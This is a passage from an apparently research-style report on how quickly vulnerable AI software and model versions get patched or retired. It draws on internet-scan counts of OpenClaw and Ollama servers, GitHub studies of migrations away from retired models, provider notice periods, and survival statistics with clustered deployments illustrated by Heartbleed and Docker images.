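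*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, instead treats Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw as three separate projects that share code. It found 17,470 instances on 3 February, of which 68.9% were under the name Clawdbot, 22.3% under Moltbot and 8.8% under OpenClaw. If the projects are separate, an old name would not indicate which version an instance runs, and Clawdbot might receive its own fix.

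Rao's interpretation is much more likely to be right. Several independent accounts describe Clawdbot and Moltbot as former names of OpenClaw, and the dates of the name changes are known. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* also contradicts itself, calling Clawdbot a fork of OpenClaw in one place and the original framework in another. It counts all the instances as vulnerable without checking their versions, though instances with the newest name had probably received the fix.

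An old name is only a rough guide to whether a panel is vulnerable. A panel named Clawdbot almost certainly predates the fix, but the name Moltbot is less conclusive because the last renaming and the fix came out at almost the same time. If every panel with an old name were vulnerable, about 78% of instances would have been vulnerable, but SecurityScorecard flagged at most 45% of addresses. Either it flagged only the clearest cases or some panels with old names were safe.

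The share of panels with an old name fell from 91% in Hunt.io's data to 78% in Rao's, but if Rao's percentages apply to all 42,900 panels, the number with an old name rose from about 15,900 to about 33,500. Some of the increase must come from better searching, and some may come from people who installed old copies after the fix. Both sets of figures measure prevalence rather than survival, since they don't show how many of the original 15,900 panels had been updated.

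### Almost six advisories a day

The fix of 29 January protected users only briefly. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. Of the 446 whose vulnerable code they could recover and analyse, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

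*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts three waves of advisories: 73 up to 16 February, 150 in the last twelve days of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April. The developers were still adding the fixes for the first wave when the second arrived. Other trackers list far fewer flaws. *ASTELD* mentions just over 100 advisories in five months on public trackers, and larger totals from companies that count differently.

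One release can repair many flaws, so an operator does not have to update 602 times. Many of the advisories concern functions that a given operator may not use. But about a third of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed were rated high or critical. If the rest were similar, OpenClaw's users learned of nearly two serious flaws a day. A copy of version 2026.1.29 installed on its release day and never updated would count as fixed in a survival curve for the January flaws, but it would have been vulnerable to other known flaws within weeks.

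The share of deployments of software like this with at least one known flaw depends on how regularly operators update, and a survival curve for a single fix describes only part of the exposure. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* found that 45.6% of the reachable services had at least one known flaw. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for 92% of the vulnerable services, so the average gives little information about less popular software.

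### Which deployments a scan can see

Model servers usually don't have to be public to be useful, unlike the websites covered by the Heartbleed scans. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to Wiz and Hartmann, though its container version accepts them from anywhere. (Cyera describes the open setting as the default without distinguishing the two versions.) Most servers that appear in a scan are therefore visible because somebody changed a setting or ran a container without a firewall.

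People who leave a server open without a password are probably also slower than average to update it, so a half-life estimated from internet scans may be too long for AI software in general. Operators of private servers may update even more slowly because they feel safe, but scans can't measure this because they don't reach those servers. That matters a great deal for some flaws, including the most prominent of the three OpenClaw flaws, which also affects copies that aren't reachable from the internet.

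Scans that check only a program's usual port, the numbered channel on which it listens, can also miss public servers. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found used a different port, as did more than half of the OpenClaw instances that Hunt.io found. The operators of the missed servers may differ from the rest. For instance, they may have put another program in front of the server and configured it themselves.

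Different scans also find different populations. Hunt.io checked 2,500 OpenClaw addresses and found 35% hosted at DigitalOcean and 26% at Alibaba, whereas SecurityScorecard found 45% of instances at Alibaba a few days later. LeakIX believes the Ollama servers it found are mostly cloud deployments and not hobbyists' home machines, but only a third are at the four hosting companies it names. SentinelLABS classifies 56% of the hosts it found as belonging to telecom networks, which include home connections. A company that rents a cloud server and a student with a gaming computer are unlikely to update at the same speed, so the mix affects any half-life calculated from such data.

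Some of the servers may be honeypots, decoys that security researchers run to imitate a vulnerable program and observe attackers. A decoy with an old version number would be counted as a server that is never patched. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of its 10,600 high-confidence servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Most of the others are probably not honeypots, since a real server also fails to respond if it has no model installed or is too slow, but the test shows that a scan can list a server on little evidence.

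Scans that rely on version numbers miss some vulnerable servers because not every server reveals its version. They also flag servers that run an old version but sit behind a program that blocks the dangerous requests, which makes them hard to attack from outside. A survival curve should count these as vulnerable if it measures patching, but not if it measures risk.

The companies that publish the counts have something to gain from large numbers. Cyera followed its advice on the memory leak with an advertisement for its own platform, which did not yet support Ollama. LeakIX used its count to argue that Ollama should require a password by default. These interests may explain why the headlines so often give the number of reachable servers, which is larger and easier to obtain than the number of vulnerable ones, though they don't make the counts wrong.

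### Repeated scans

A real survival curve requires version numbers from the same servers on a series of dates. No study appears to have published these for Ollama or OpenClaw, although several companies have some of the data.

SentinelLABS and Censys come closest to the data a survival analysis needs, with 7.23 million observations over 293 days, but they published no version numbers. LeakIX scans continuously and can tell which servers have the 2024 flaw, but it has published only one count. SecuritySenses' *Exposed OpenClaw Deployments are Turning Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes SecurityScorecard's public dashboard of exposed OpenClaw instances. Hunt.io found a way to identify an instance's OpenClaw version even when the control panel doesn't display it. Each release gives the panel's files different names, which anyone who loads the page can read. Weekly scans that recorded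 these names would date each update to within a week.

Such a record could also separate late arrivals from the original servers and show how many servers disappear before anyone updates them. That number would be large, since SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, and a host seen once can never add an update to the survival curve. Another 13%, roughly 23,000 hosts, produced three quarters of all observations. These hosts would supply most of the information about patching, but their operators may behave quite differently from operators whose servers were online for a day.

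Changing IP addresses would be the hardest problem. When a home connection gets a new address, an unpatched server seems to vanish and another seems to appear elsewhere. An analyst could treat the first server as censored, but if they also counted the second as a late installation, they would overestimate how many people were still installing the old version. Cloud servers tend to keep their addresses longer, so a first survival curve would be more reliable for them than for home computers.

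## Code-repository studies of how long applications keep a model version

An application that calls a hosted model runs no model server that an internet scan could find, but its source code usually names the model, so public code repositories record when developers switch to another version. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) uses these records to study what developers did when a provider retired a model, and other studies have tracked downloadable models in a similar way. None of these studies measures time from the release of a fix, so their evidence on patching is indirect.

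### How exposure to a hosted model ends

Installed software becomes safe one copy at a time, whereas the provider of a hosted model can end the exposure of all its customers in one step. If developers have pinned a flawed version, its survival curve falls slowly as they move away and then drops to zero when the provider retires the version. Let $G(t)$ be the share of developers who would still be using the version after $t$ days if it stayed available, and let $R$ be the number of days from the fix to the retirement. Then

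$$S(t) = \begin{cases} G(t) & \text{if } t < R \\ 0 & \text{if } t \ge R \end{cases}$$

Retirement cuts off the tail, however heavy $G$ is. The exceptions are customers with dedicated capacity and cloud platforms that set a later date.

The value of $R$ depends on the provider, and some versions last much longer than others. The table uses dates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's latest announcements. Each version's life starts at its release or at the date in its name.

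| Version | Notice | Total life | Requests after the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 92 days | 891 days | fail |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 days | 774 days | fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | 532 days | go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 397 days | fail |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11 days | 111 days | go to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days | 63 days | go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

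Published policies are only a rough guide to these dates. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 instead of the promised six, and its deprecation page doesn't explain why. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains a complaint that this shutdown comes "without required notice". Anthropic gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days in each of its six announcements since December 2025.

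Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so retirement dates usually don't depend on flaws. It tells developers that its newest models will stay available for at least a year after release. If a successor fixed a flaw in one of them after two months, applications pinned to the older model could keep the flaw for another ten months or more. Retirement may not be final, since Anthropic is still working out when to offer continued access to older models.

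Google increasingly redirects requests for retired models instead of letting them fail. From 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This ends exposure to the old version even if the developer does nothing, but it also overrides developers who pinned a version so they could test any replacement first. Some requests may still fail because the new model brings incompatible changes in how applications call it, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement. On Google's separate cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to the platform's documentation.

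A provider can also stop new use of an old version before retiring it. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. The same restriction on a flawed version would prevent new customers from adopting it after a fix is available. Similar late arrivals make server scans hard to interpret.

Companies that resell access to a model can act even earlier than its developer. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) announced that GitHub would remove Gemini 2.5 Pro from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 31 July, four months before Google began redirecting requests. Copilot's users did not have to do anything to remove the model.

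### What 5,139 code changes show

Kim searched public code on GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's files) whose messages combined the name of a retired model or interface with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". The search returned 22,555 commits, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The timing analysis uses the 3,933 that concerned retirements already in effect, and 72% of these came after the shutdown date.

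Two people independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from the retired model. Some of the others only updated a list of models. False matches were more common before the shutdown than after it, so Kim weighted the matches from each period by the share that were genuine. This raised the estimate to 82%, with a 95% range of 79% to 84%.

Developers who missed the shutdown date often missed it by months. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of that date, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

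The size of the task does not explain these delays. Half of the migrations changed no more than two files, and simple applications typically needed six new lines of code. Applications built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because their developers had to start again from a new base model, yet they were no later than the simple ones. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones, and projects with software designed to make switching models easy were about as late as the rest.

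Some developers did not know they had a problem. Providers email the account that uses the model, but that account may belong to a contractor who has left. In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error from its users; one dog-breed identifier, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

An application that migrated late was not necessarily broken until then. The two readers classified 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs of a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. Late repairs were therefore only about a third of all migrations. Some of the other applications were probably not in use, and some developers may have switched models earlier and removed the old name from the code later. The retirement of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also in the study, did not cause requests to fail, because Google redirected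 them to the next version.

Researchers also can't tell much from a commit about how many copies of the code are running. The commit may belong to a student project that nobody runs or to a program with thousands of installations, whose operators still have to install the new code.

### Who is missing from the data

For the late changes alone, a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of about 0.83 passes close to all three published points. On this curve, half of the late changes are made within 11 weeks of the shutdown, and reaching 90% takes about four times as long. The ratio of the 90% time to the 50% time was around 15 in the data on Chrome and company networks, so the tail seems much lighter here.

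But this light tail may come from how Kim collected the data, which include only projects that have already migrated. The slowest projects are therefore missing, as are those that will never migrate. Statisticians call this right truncation. Unlike with censoring, the number of unfinished cases is unknown, so the Kaplan-Meier method cannot correct for them.

The study therefore cannot show a plateau. If, for every project that migrated late, another never migrated, then 27.5% of the projects still using the model at its shutdown would have changed within three months, not 55%, and the curve would level off at one half. Kim acknowledges that the study under-represents abandoned projects. Fewer than 1% of the repositories in the sample carry GitHub's "archived" label, but many owners abandon a project without applying the label.

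The search terms probably create a bias in the other direction. One was "model_not_found", an error that developers mostly see after a shutdown. A developer who replaced the model early, with a message such as "use a better model", would not appear in the search. The 82% is therefore probably too high as a share of all migrations. As a share of all applications that used a retired model, it could be too high or too low, because counting the projects that never migrated would raise the share.

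### Whether projects learn

In the study, 85 repositories went through two or more retirements. Kim found that 73% of their first migrations came after the shutdown, as did 73% of their later ones. The 95% range for the difference extends 13 percentage points in either direction, so the data rule out only a large improvement. Projects seemed to recover faster with experience, as the median delay after the shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

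These repeated observations could also show whether the same projects are late each time. Among projects with two retirements, about 53% would have been late both times if the first delay were unrelated to the second, compared with 73% if the same projects were always late. Kim's paper does not report the actual share, although its data set should contain it.

### The effect of notice

Developers migrated late less often when they had more notice. The table groups the retirements for which Kim reports both the official notice and the unweighted share of late migrations.

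| Notice | Retirements | Share of migrations after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | six by Anthropic | 79% to 98% |
| 179 to 234 days | five by OpenAI | 59% to 97% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

In a regression on the individual commits, doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late migration by about 60%. This result depends heavily on the retirement of the Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots with memory and tools. Across the other eleven retirements, the rank correlation between notice and lateness is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance. The short notices all came from Anthropic and the long ones from OpenAI, so differences between their customers could also explain part of the effect. Among Anthropic's retirements, the one with the longest notice had the highest share of late migrations.

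The figure for the Assistants API is also likely to rise. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026, and Kim finished collecting data in September. If only 27% of late changes are made within a month of a shutdown, Kim's data missed most of them, and the final share could be more than a third. That would still be much lower than for any other retirement in the table. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

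The case of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that a shutdown date must be firm to have an effect. Google gave an earliest possible shutdown date when it released the model, later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and then postponed it to 1 June. Developers moved away from the model at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, with no rush before or after the shutdown. Kim dates the postponement to early March, but Google's release notes list the June date on 18 February, so comparisons of the weeks before and after the postponement are unreliable.

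### A safety fix without a deadline

Retirement gives developers a much stronger reason to act than a safety fix does. When a provider releases a safer version and leaves the old one running, the application keeps working. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, Kim counted 25 times as many migrations as in an average week of the two months before. The search terms may exaggerate this jump, but most of these developers clearly did not act until the old model was gone.

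Behaviour before the shutdown is therefore a better guide to how applications would respond to a safety fix. About 11% of the migrations away from Anthropic's models came before the shutdown, usually during a notice period of about two months. Assuming a constant hazard, this implies a half-life of about a year. The same calculation for OpenAI's six-month notices gives a half-life between eight months and eleven years, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

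These half-lives come from developers who knew, or could have known, that they had to switch versions soon. Without a deadline, they might have switched even more slowly. A widely publicised flaw could speed up switching, as Heartbleed sped up the patching of web servers.

The sample also consists of people who had stayed with an old model after better ones came out, because Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 about 197 days after releasing Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a flaw in Sonnet 4, the study would have left out everyone who switched in about the first 167 days. A survival curve that started at the fix would include them and could fall much faster at first.

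### Less breakage or less exposure

Kim recommends longer notice because it seems to prevent outages and loses the provider few customers. Only 8% of the migrations went to another provider. For a flawed model, however, longer notice also prolongs exposure to the flaw.

Suppose 1,000 applications use a flawed model version, and the provider announces the version's retirement on the day it releases the fix. With 60 days' notice, about 890 would still depend on the old version at the shutdown if they behave like applications that used Anthropic's models. If developers leave at a steady pace, the average application would be exposed for 57 days. With a year's notice, only 140 to 370 would still depend on it at the shutdown if they behave like those that used the Assistants API, but the average exposure would be 208 to 250 days. The longer notice would therefore put at least 500 fewer applications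 at risk of an outage, but roughly quadruple the average exposure.

Whether a quick shutdown is better depends on the flaw. Occasional rude answers are a smaller problem than a hospital scheduling system that stops working, but a model that strangers can easily trick into leaking customers' data may justify a shutdown within days, which OpenAI's policy allows. Redirecting requests to a replacement model avoids much of the trade-off if the replacement behaves well enough in applications that nobody has tested with it.

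### Models that developers download

No provider can retire weights that people have already downloaded. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 Python projects on GitHub that load open models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. It compared each release of a project with the next, starting from the first release that used a model, which gave 2,814 pairs from 310 of the projects.

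| | Models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 406 (14.4%) | 1,073 (38.1%) |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements by a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to another version | not counted | 38.9% |

Developers changed models about a third as often as they changed libraries, and they mostly added new models without removing the old ones. Among projects whose number of models grew, the typical project doubled it. An application that adds a safer model is still exposed if it keeps calling the old one.

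Developers replaced a model in only 25 of the 2,814 pairs and removed one in 47. These may overlap, so at most 2.6% of new releases removed or replaced a model. At that rate, half of the projects would go through more than 25 releases without doing either. This number cannot be converted into days because the time between releases ranged from about a week to about a year across projects.

Developers' explanations are also discouraging. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a stated reason for 328 changes. The most common was new functionality (37%), followed by gaps in testing (33%), which developers often filled by adding another model to test with. None of the 20 categories of reasons concerns a security or safety flaw in a model. The closest is poor or inconsistent output, which accounts for four changes. But developers gave no reason for 77% of all changes, and there may have been few well-known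 flaws with an available fix.

These results probably describe large chat models less well than older, smaller ones. Projects added BERT, a language model from 2018, more often than any other model, and some of the models were used only in tests. The sample also favours active projects with regular releases, which are likely to be better maintained than most.

Another weakness of the comparison with libraries is that it counts a move to a new version of the same library as an update but has no such category for models. Developers of open models sometimes change the weights without changing the name. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Open-Source Software* (Koohjani and Costa, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 52,000 models in which 41% of updates to the weight files did not show up in the model's name. An application that loads the model by name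 normally gets the new weights the next time it downloads the file, unless its developer has pinned a particular revision. A fix released this way could spread without a change to the application's code, and the study would miss it.

Developers can be slow to publish fixed weights. Many keep their training code on GitHub and distribute the finished model through Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined 325 families of models and found that activity on GitHub took an average of about 16 days to show up on Hugging Face, and that some improvements never appeared there. They matched changes by type and timing without tracing individual fixes, so the 16-day average is only a rough guide. A survival curve for a model should start when users can download the repaired weights, not when the developer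 changes the training code.

Koohjani and Costa planned the study that would come closest to a survival curve for open models. They proposed to examine each commit made to several hundred popular projects between July 2022 and December 2024 and use the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long each model stayed in the code. Unlike Kim's data, theirs would include projects that still used a model when observation ended. They do not appear to have published any results.

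Even with results, that curve would start when a project adopted a model, so it would not show how developers respond to a fix. The plan also identifies a model partly by the file that loads it and the settings in the call. If a developer moved the call to another file, the analysis could record the same model as one removal and one new adoption, which would make the estimated lifetimes too short. To measure patching, a researcher would have to choose a model with a known flaw, start on the day its developer released a repaired version, and follow every project that used the model on that day.

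### Models in research papers

Scientific papers offer a larger record of which models people use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. It defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan.

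This suggests that researchers move to new models faster than they used to, but it doesn't show how long deployed applications keep a model. Yearly counts of papers measure new use, so they are more like counts of new installations than counts of surviving copies. A model could disappear from new papers while old applications still call it, and a paper can appear long after its authors last ran the model.

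*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that was already shut down. These percentages measure how many experiments nobody can repeat through the official service, not how many applications still run an old version. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact version, and records like these would often not show whether an application had used a flawed version or its repaired successor.

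## Evidence on deployers that are not independent

When a provider redirects a retired model name, all the applications that use it change version on the same day. A hosting company can likewise patch thousands of servers with one script. Most survival estimates still assume that each deployment gets the fix independently of the others.

Deployments can depend on each other in three ways. They may have the same flaw because they contain the same code or weights. They may get the fix together because one party updates them all. And attackers may hit them together because one attack works on every copy. The first can occur without the second, as when copies of an open model on a thousand private servers share a flaw but their owners update them separately.

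### How clusters widen the error

Let $N$ be the number of deployments that were vulnerable on the day of the fix, and let $p = S(t)$ be the probability that any one of them is still vulnerable $t$ days later. Suppose they form equal clusters of $m$ deployments, where a cluster is a group that one party updates or that gets its updates through one channel. The variance of the share still vulnerable is

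$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

where $\hat p$ is the share that turns out to be vulnerable and $\rho$ is the correlation, within a cluster, between one deployment still being vulnerable and another still being vulnerable. The term outside the square brackets is the usual variance for independent deployments. The term $(m-1)\rho$ appears because each deployment has $m-1$ partners whose outcomes tend to match its own. The formula assumes that separate clusters are independent of each other.

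The table applies it to 10,000 deployments in ten clusters of 1,000, with $p = 0.3$. The effective number is the number of independent deployments that would give the same variance.

| Correlation $\rho$ within a cluster | Standard deviation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 910 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1 (each cluster patches at once) | 14.5 | 10 |

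The expected share of deployments still vulnerable is 30% in every row. Dependence changes only how far the share in a particular case can be from 30%. If all the deployments in a cluster patch at the same time, there is a 15% chance that half or more of all deployments are still vulnerable, which would be practically impossible if they patched independently. When clusters are this large, even a correlation of 0.01 triples the standard deviation, and an analyst would struggle to detect a correlation that small in a pair of servers.

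A shared-frailty model describes where such a correlation might come from. Frailty, the hidden multiplier on the hazard, belonged to a single deployer in the theory of mixing. Here all members of cluster $j$ have the same multiplier $Z_j$, so each has the hazard $Z_j\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average hazard. Once $Z_j$ is known, the members patch independently. If $Z_j$ has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\theta$, the average survival curve is the same as before, $S(t) = (1+\theta\lambda t)^{-1/\theta}$, but the correlation within a cluster is

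$$\rho(t) = \frac{(1+2\theta\lambda t)^{-1/\theta} - S(t)^2}{S(t)\,\bigl(1-S(t)\bigr)}$$

The first term in the numerator is the probability that two members of a cluster are both still vulnerable on day $t$. With $\theta = 2$ and a half-life of 45 days, the correlation is 0.26 after a week, 0.51 after 45 days and 0.64 after a year. It rises because chance determines which deployments are patched in the first week, whereas most deployments that are still vulnerable after a year belong to slow clusters. Dependence therefore makes the tail the most uncertain part of the curve relative to its size. On average, 20% of deployments are still vulnerable after a year. If 10,000 deployments form ten clusters, the standard deviation of that share is 10 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if each deployment has its own frailty.

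Both kinds of frailty give the same average curve, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from a single curve and has to know which deployments belong together. When deployments are clustered, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is still a reasonable estimate of the average curve, but Greenwood's formula greatly understates its error. The usual remedy is to calculate the error by resampling whole clusters instead of single deployments, though even that is rough with only ten clusters.

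A shared frailty model also makes patching look too gradual, because even a fast cluster patches one machine at a time. When an administrator updates every server with one command, they are all patched on the same date, and the survival curve drops in a step.

### A day in April 2014

After Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues scanned popular websites and random samples of all public internet addresses. Two days after the announcement, 5.9% of the servers that offered encrypted web connections were vulnerable, or about 2.0 million machines. Ten networks held 57.4% of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6% of all servers that offered encrypted web connections.

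Between the afternoon of 22 April and the afternoon of 23 April, the vulnerable share fell from 4.6% to 2.6%. In the first eight hours, Minotavar Computers patched 29% of its systems, ZeXoTeK 60% and Euclid Systems 43%. If these networks still had as many vulnerable servers as on 9 April, their patching would have lowered the vulnerable share by 0.8 percentage points, the same fall that the scans recorded in those hours. Minotavar finished patching the next day, and Euclid and another hosting company, Vivid, patched more of their systems.

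A smooth curve would not have shown this one-day drop. The vulnerable share was 6.0% on 9 April and 4.6% on 22 April, which implies a half-life of 34 days under a constant hazard. At that rate, the share would have reached 2.6% around 20 May, four weeks later than it did. Yet the same curve predicts 1.9% for 4 June, which matches the scan from that day. An analyst who had only those three scans would have seen an almost perfectly exponential decline, although much of it came from a few companies on one day and patching was much slower afterwards.

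The published shares allow a rough estimate of how many independent decisions lay behind the two million servers. When clusters differ in size and each acts as one, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is cluster $i$'s share of the vulnerable servers. The squared shares of the ten networks add up to 0.0624, so the effective number is about 16. This treats the other 42.6% of the servers as if they were spread over countless tiny networks. If they were instead in networks as large as the tenth on the list, the effective number would be just under 15. With 16 units and $p = 0.3$, the standard deviation is 11.5 percentage points. For two million independent servers it would be 0.03.

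But a network is often the wrong cluster. Amazon and the German hosting company Hetzner rent out machines, and many of the vulnerable ones on their networks ran public websites, so thousands of separate customers probably had to patch them. The vulnerable machines on internet provider Comcast's network were security devices made by Fortinet, whose owners had to wait for a fix from Fortinet whichever network they were on. The next table gives some indication of who controlled the machines. Its last column, calculated from the other two, is the approximate share of each network's encrypted web servers that were vulnerable on 9 April.

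| Network | Share of all vulnerable servers | Share of all servers | Vulnerable within the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minotavar | 18.5% | 1.7% | 65% |
| ZeXoTeK | 13.0% | 0.9% | 85% |
| ACCESSPEOPLE | 7.4% | 0.7% | 60% |
| Amazon (two networks) | 8.7% | 1.7% | 30% |
| Hetzner | 2.6% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Comcast | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5% |

If a company sets up all its servers in the same way, either nearly all of them or nearly none should have the flaw. ZeXoTeK comes close to that pattern, and its vulnerable servers all displayed the same default page. The servers on Amazon's networks look more like they were set up by different customers who made their own choices.

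Treating each network as one decision-maker therefore overstates dependence, but only slightly. If only the five hosting companies whose servers showed that default page count as clusters, and every other server counts as independent, the effective number rises from 16 to 17.5. Minotavar and ZeXoTeK account for more than four-fifths of the sum of squares, so it matters more whether each of them really acted as a single decision-maker. A correlation of 0.5 within each network would double the effective number to about 32. The figure could also be too high, since the formula ignores anything the networks had in common.

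The same caution applies to AI software. In Hunt.io's scan of OpenClaw, DigitalOcean and Alibaba hosted most of the addresses, so counting each hosting company as one decision-maker would give an effective number of decision-makers of five at most. The true number is probably far higher, because these companies mostly rent out machines on which customers install OpenClaw themselves. For a hosted model that updates automatically, the effective number is close to one, so the survival curve is a single step and only its date needs to be estimated.

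### Fixes that travel down a chain

Deployments can also depend on the same supplier of code. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) analyzed about four million releases of Java libraries. Only 1% of the releases had a known flaw in their own code, but another 46.8% inherited one from a library they depended on. On average, each library that had ever had a flaw of its own had about 18,000 releases depending on it directly and 143,000 depending on it through one other library. These numbers show how widely a flaw can spread, but not how many programs attackers could exploit, since a program may never call the flawed part of a library.

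Software containers offer the best data on whether a fix spreads as easily as the flaw. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers usually build an image on top of another one, the base image, which supplies the operating system or a programming language. Nobody can change an image after publication, so to deliver a fix, the maintainers of the base image publish a new one, and the maintainers of each derived image rebuild theirs on top of it.

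In *Death Is Not the End*, Tekin, Suciu and colleagues followed 9,156 vulnerabilities through more than 750,000 official images of 137 applications on Docker, the most popular container system, from 2018 to 2024. The official images rebuild automatically when their base image changes, and half of these automatic updates reached the derived image within a day. When maintainers had to switch to a different version of the base by hand, the median delay was 74 days.

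Even so, 78% of inherited vulnerabilities were still unresolved 30 days after disclosure. The clock starts when the flaw becomes public or enters the image, whichever is later, and the base image may not have a fix by then, so this figure is not a value of $S(30)$ as defined for a fix. Much of the delay must come from waiting for a fixed base image, because rebuilding takes so little time. The study also stops counting when the repaired image is published. Running copies stay exposed for longer, because their operators still have to download the new image and restart.

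Over the whole period, automatic rebuilds resolved 63.8% of the inherited vulnerabilities. Image maintainers resolved 4.5% by moving to another base version and 3.3% by replacing the flawed component themselves. The largest identified group among the remaining 28.4% made up 11% of the total. These vulnerabilities persisted because the base version had reached its end of life and was no longer updated, so automatic rebuilds brought in no fixes. Fewer than 1% of them were later fixed by other means, and on average the flaw stayed in the image for another 303 days.

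Discontinued base images cause this plateau, and each one can affect many images at once. When centos:7, a version of the CentOS operating system, reached its end of life, 69 image versions of seven applications stopped receiving its fixes, although their maintainers continued to rebuild them for an average of 187 days. The share stuck behind a discontinued base rose with the length of the chain, from 10% when the flaw came from the image directly below to 23% when it came from three or more levels down. A maintainer chooses only the image directly below and may not notice that one deeper in the chain has been discontinued.

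One failure can also delay many images without stopping them for good. When a new version of Alpine, a small Linux distribution, failed to build for one type of processor, the PHP and Node.js images that depended on it came out 50 days late.

Tekin and colleagues also read 54 discussions about late fixes. In half of them, maintainers said they were waiting for a new base image, even though they could have applied the patch themselves. Automation had led them to rely on their supplier when they didn't have to. It may also have made them less responsive to danger, since only 5.4% of the vulnerabilities with a published exploit got a fix within 30 days of the exploit's publication. By contrast, patching of ordinary servers sped up again after Code Red and similar attacks.

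These results required a different survival model. Tekin and colleagues estimated the probability of each outcome separately, as Putter and Andersen recommend, instead of treating an image whose base had reached its end of life as censored. Their half a million observations of inherited flaws are still less informative than the same number of independent observations would be, because one new base image can close the same flaw in dozens of derived images overnight.

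### Two copies on one computer

An owner sometimes has to fix the same flaw twice because two programs share code. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in shared code, 69 of them in Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The patches for both programs came out on the same day in only seven cases. The median gap was 11 days and the longest was 118. Attackers often have enough time to use the first patch to build an attack on the other program, since the median time from disclosure to the first recorded exploit was 19 days.

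The Flash flaw that attackers exploited in 2011 was also in Adobe Reader, which contained its own copy of the Flash code. Reader's patch came out six days after Flash's, but users installed it faster. Half of the vulnerable copies of Reader were patched after 152 days, while fewer than half of the vulnerable copies of Flash were patched by the end of the study.

A computer with both programs is safe only when both have the patch. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the shares of vulnerable copies of the two programs. If patching one has nothing to do with patching the other, the share of computers with at least one vulnerable copy is

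$$1 - (1 - S_1)(1 - S_2)$$

On day 152, 50% of Reader copies were still vulnerable, and the share for Flash was higher. If patching one program were independent of patching the other, at least 75% of the computers with both would still have been open to attack. If the same people were quick to patch both, the share could have been as low as Flash's own. If those who patched Reader were exactly the ones who neglected Flash, it would have been 100%. Patches protect more computers when the same owners install both, because a computer with only one of them is still open to attack.

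In *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*, Dumitraș explains that vendors accept the problem because a program that brings its own copy of a library, and updates it through its own channel, is less likely to break when something else on the computer changes. The drawback is that owners who have installed one patch may wrongly believe they are safe. A company could easily make this mistake with an AI model if it runs one copy on a model server and uses a product into which a supplier has built another.

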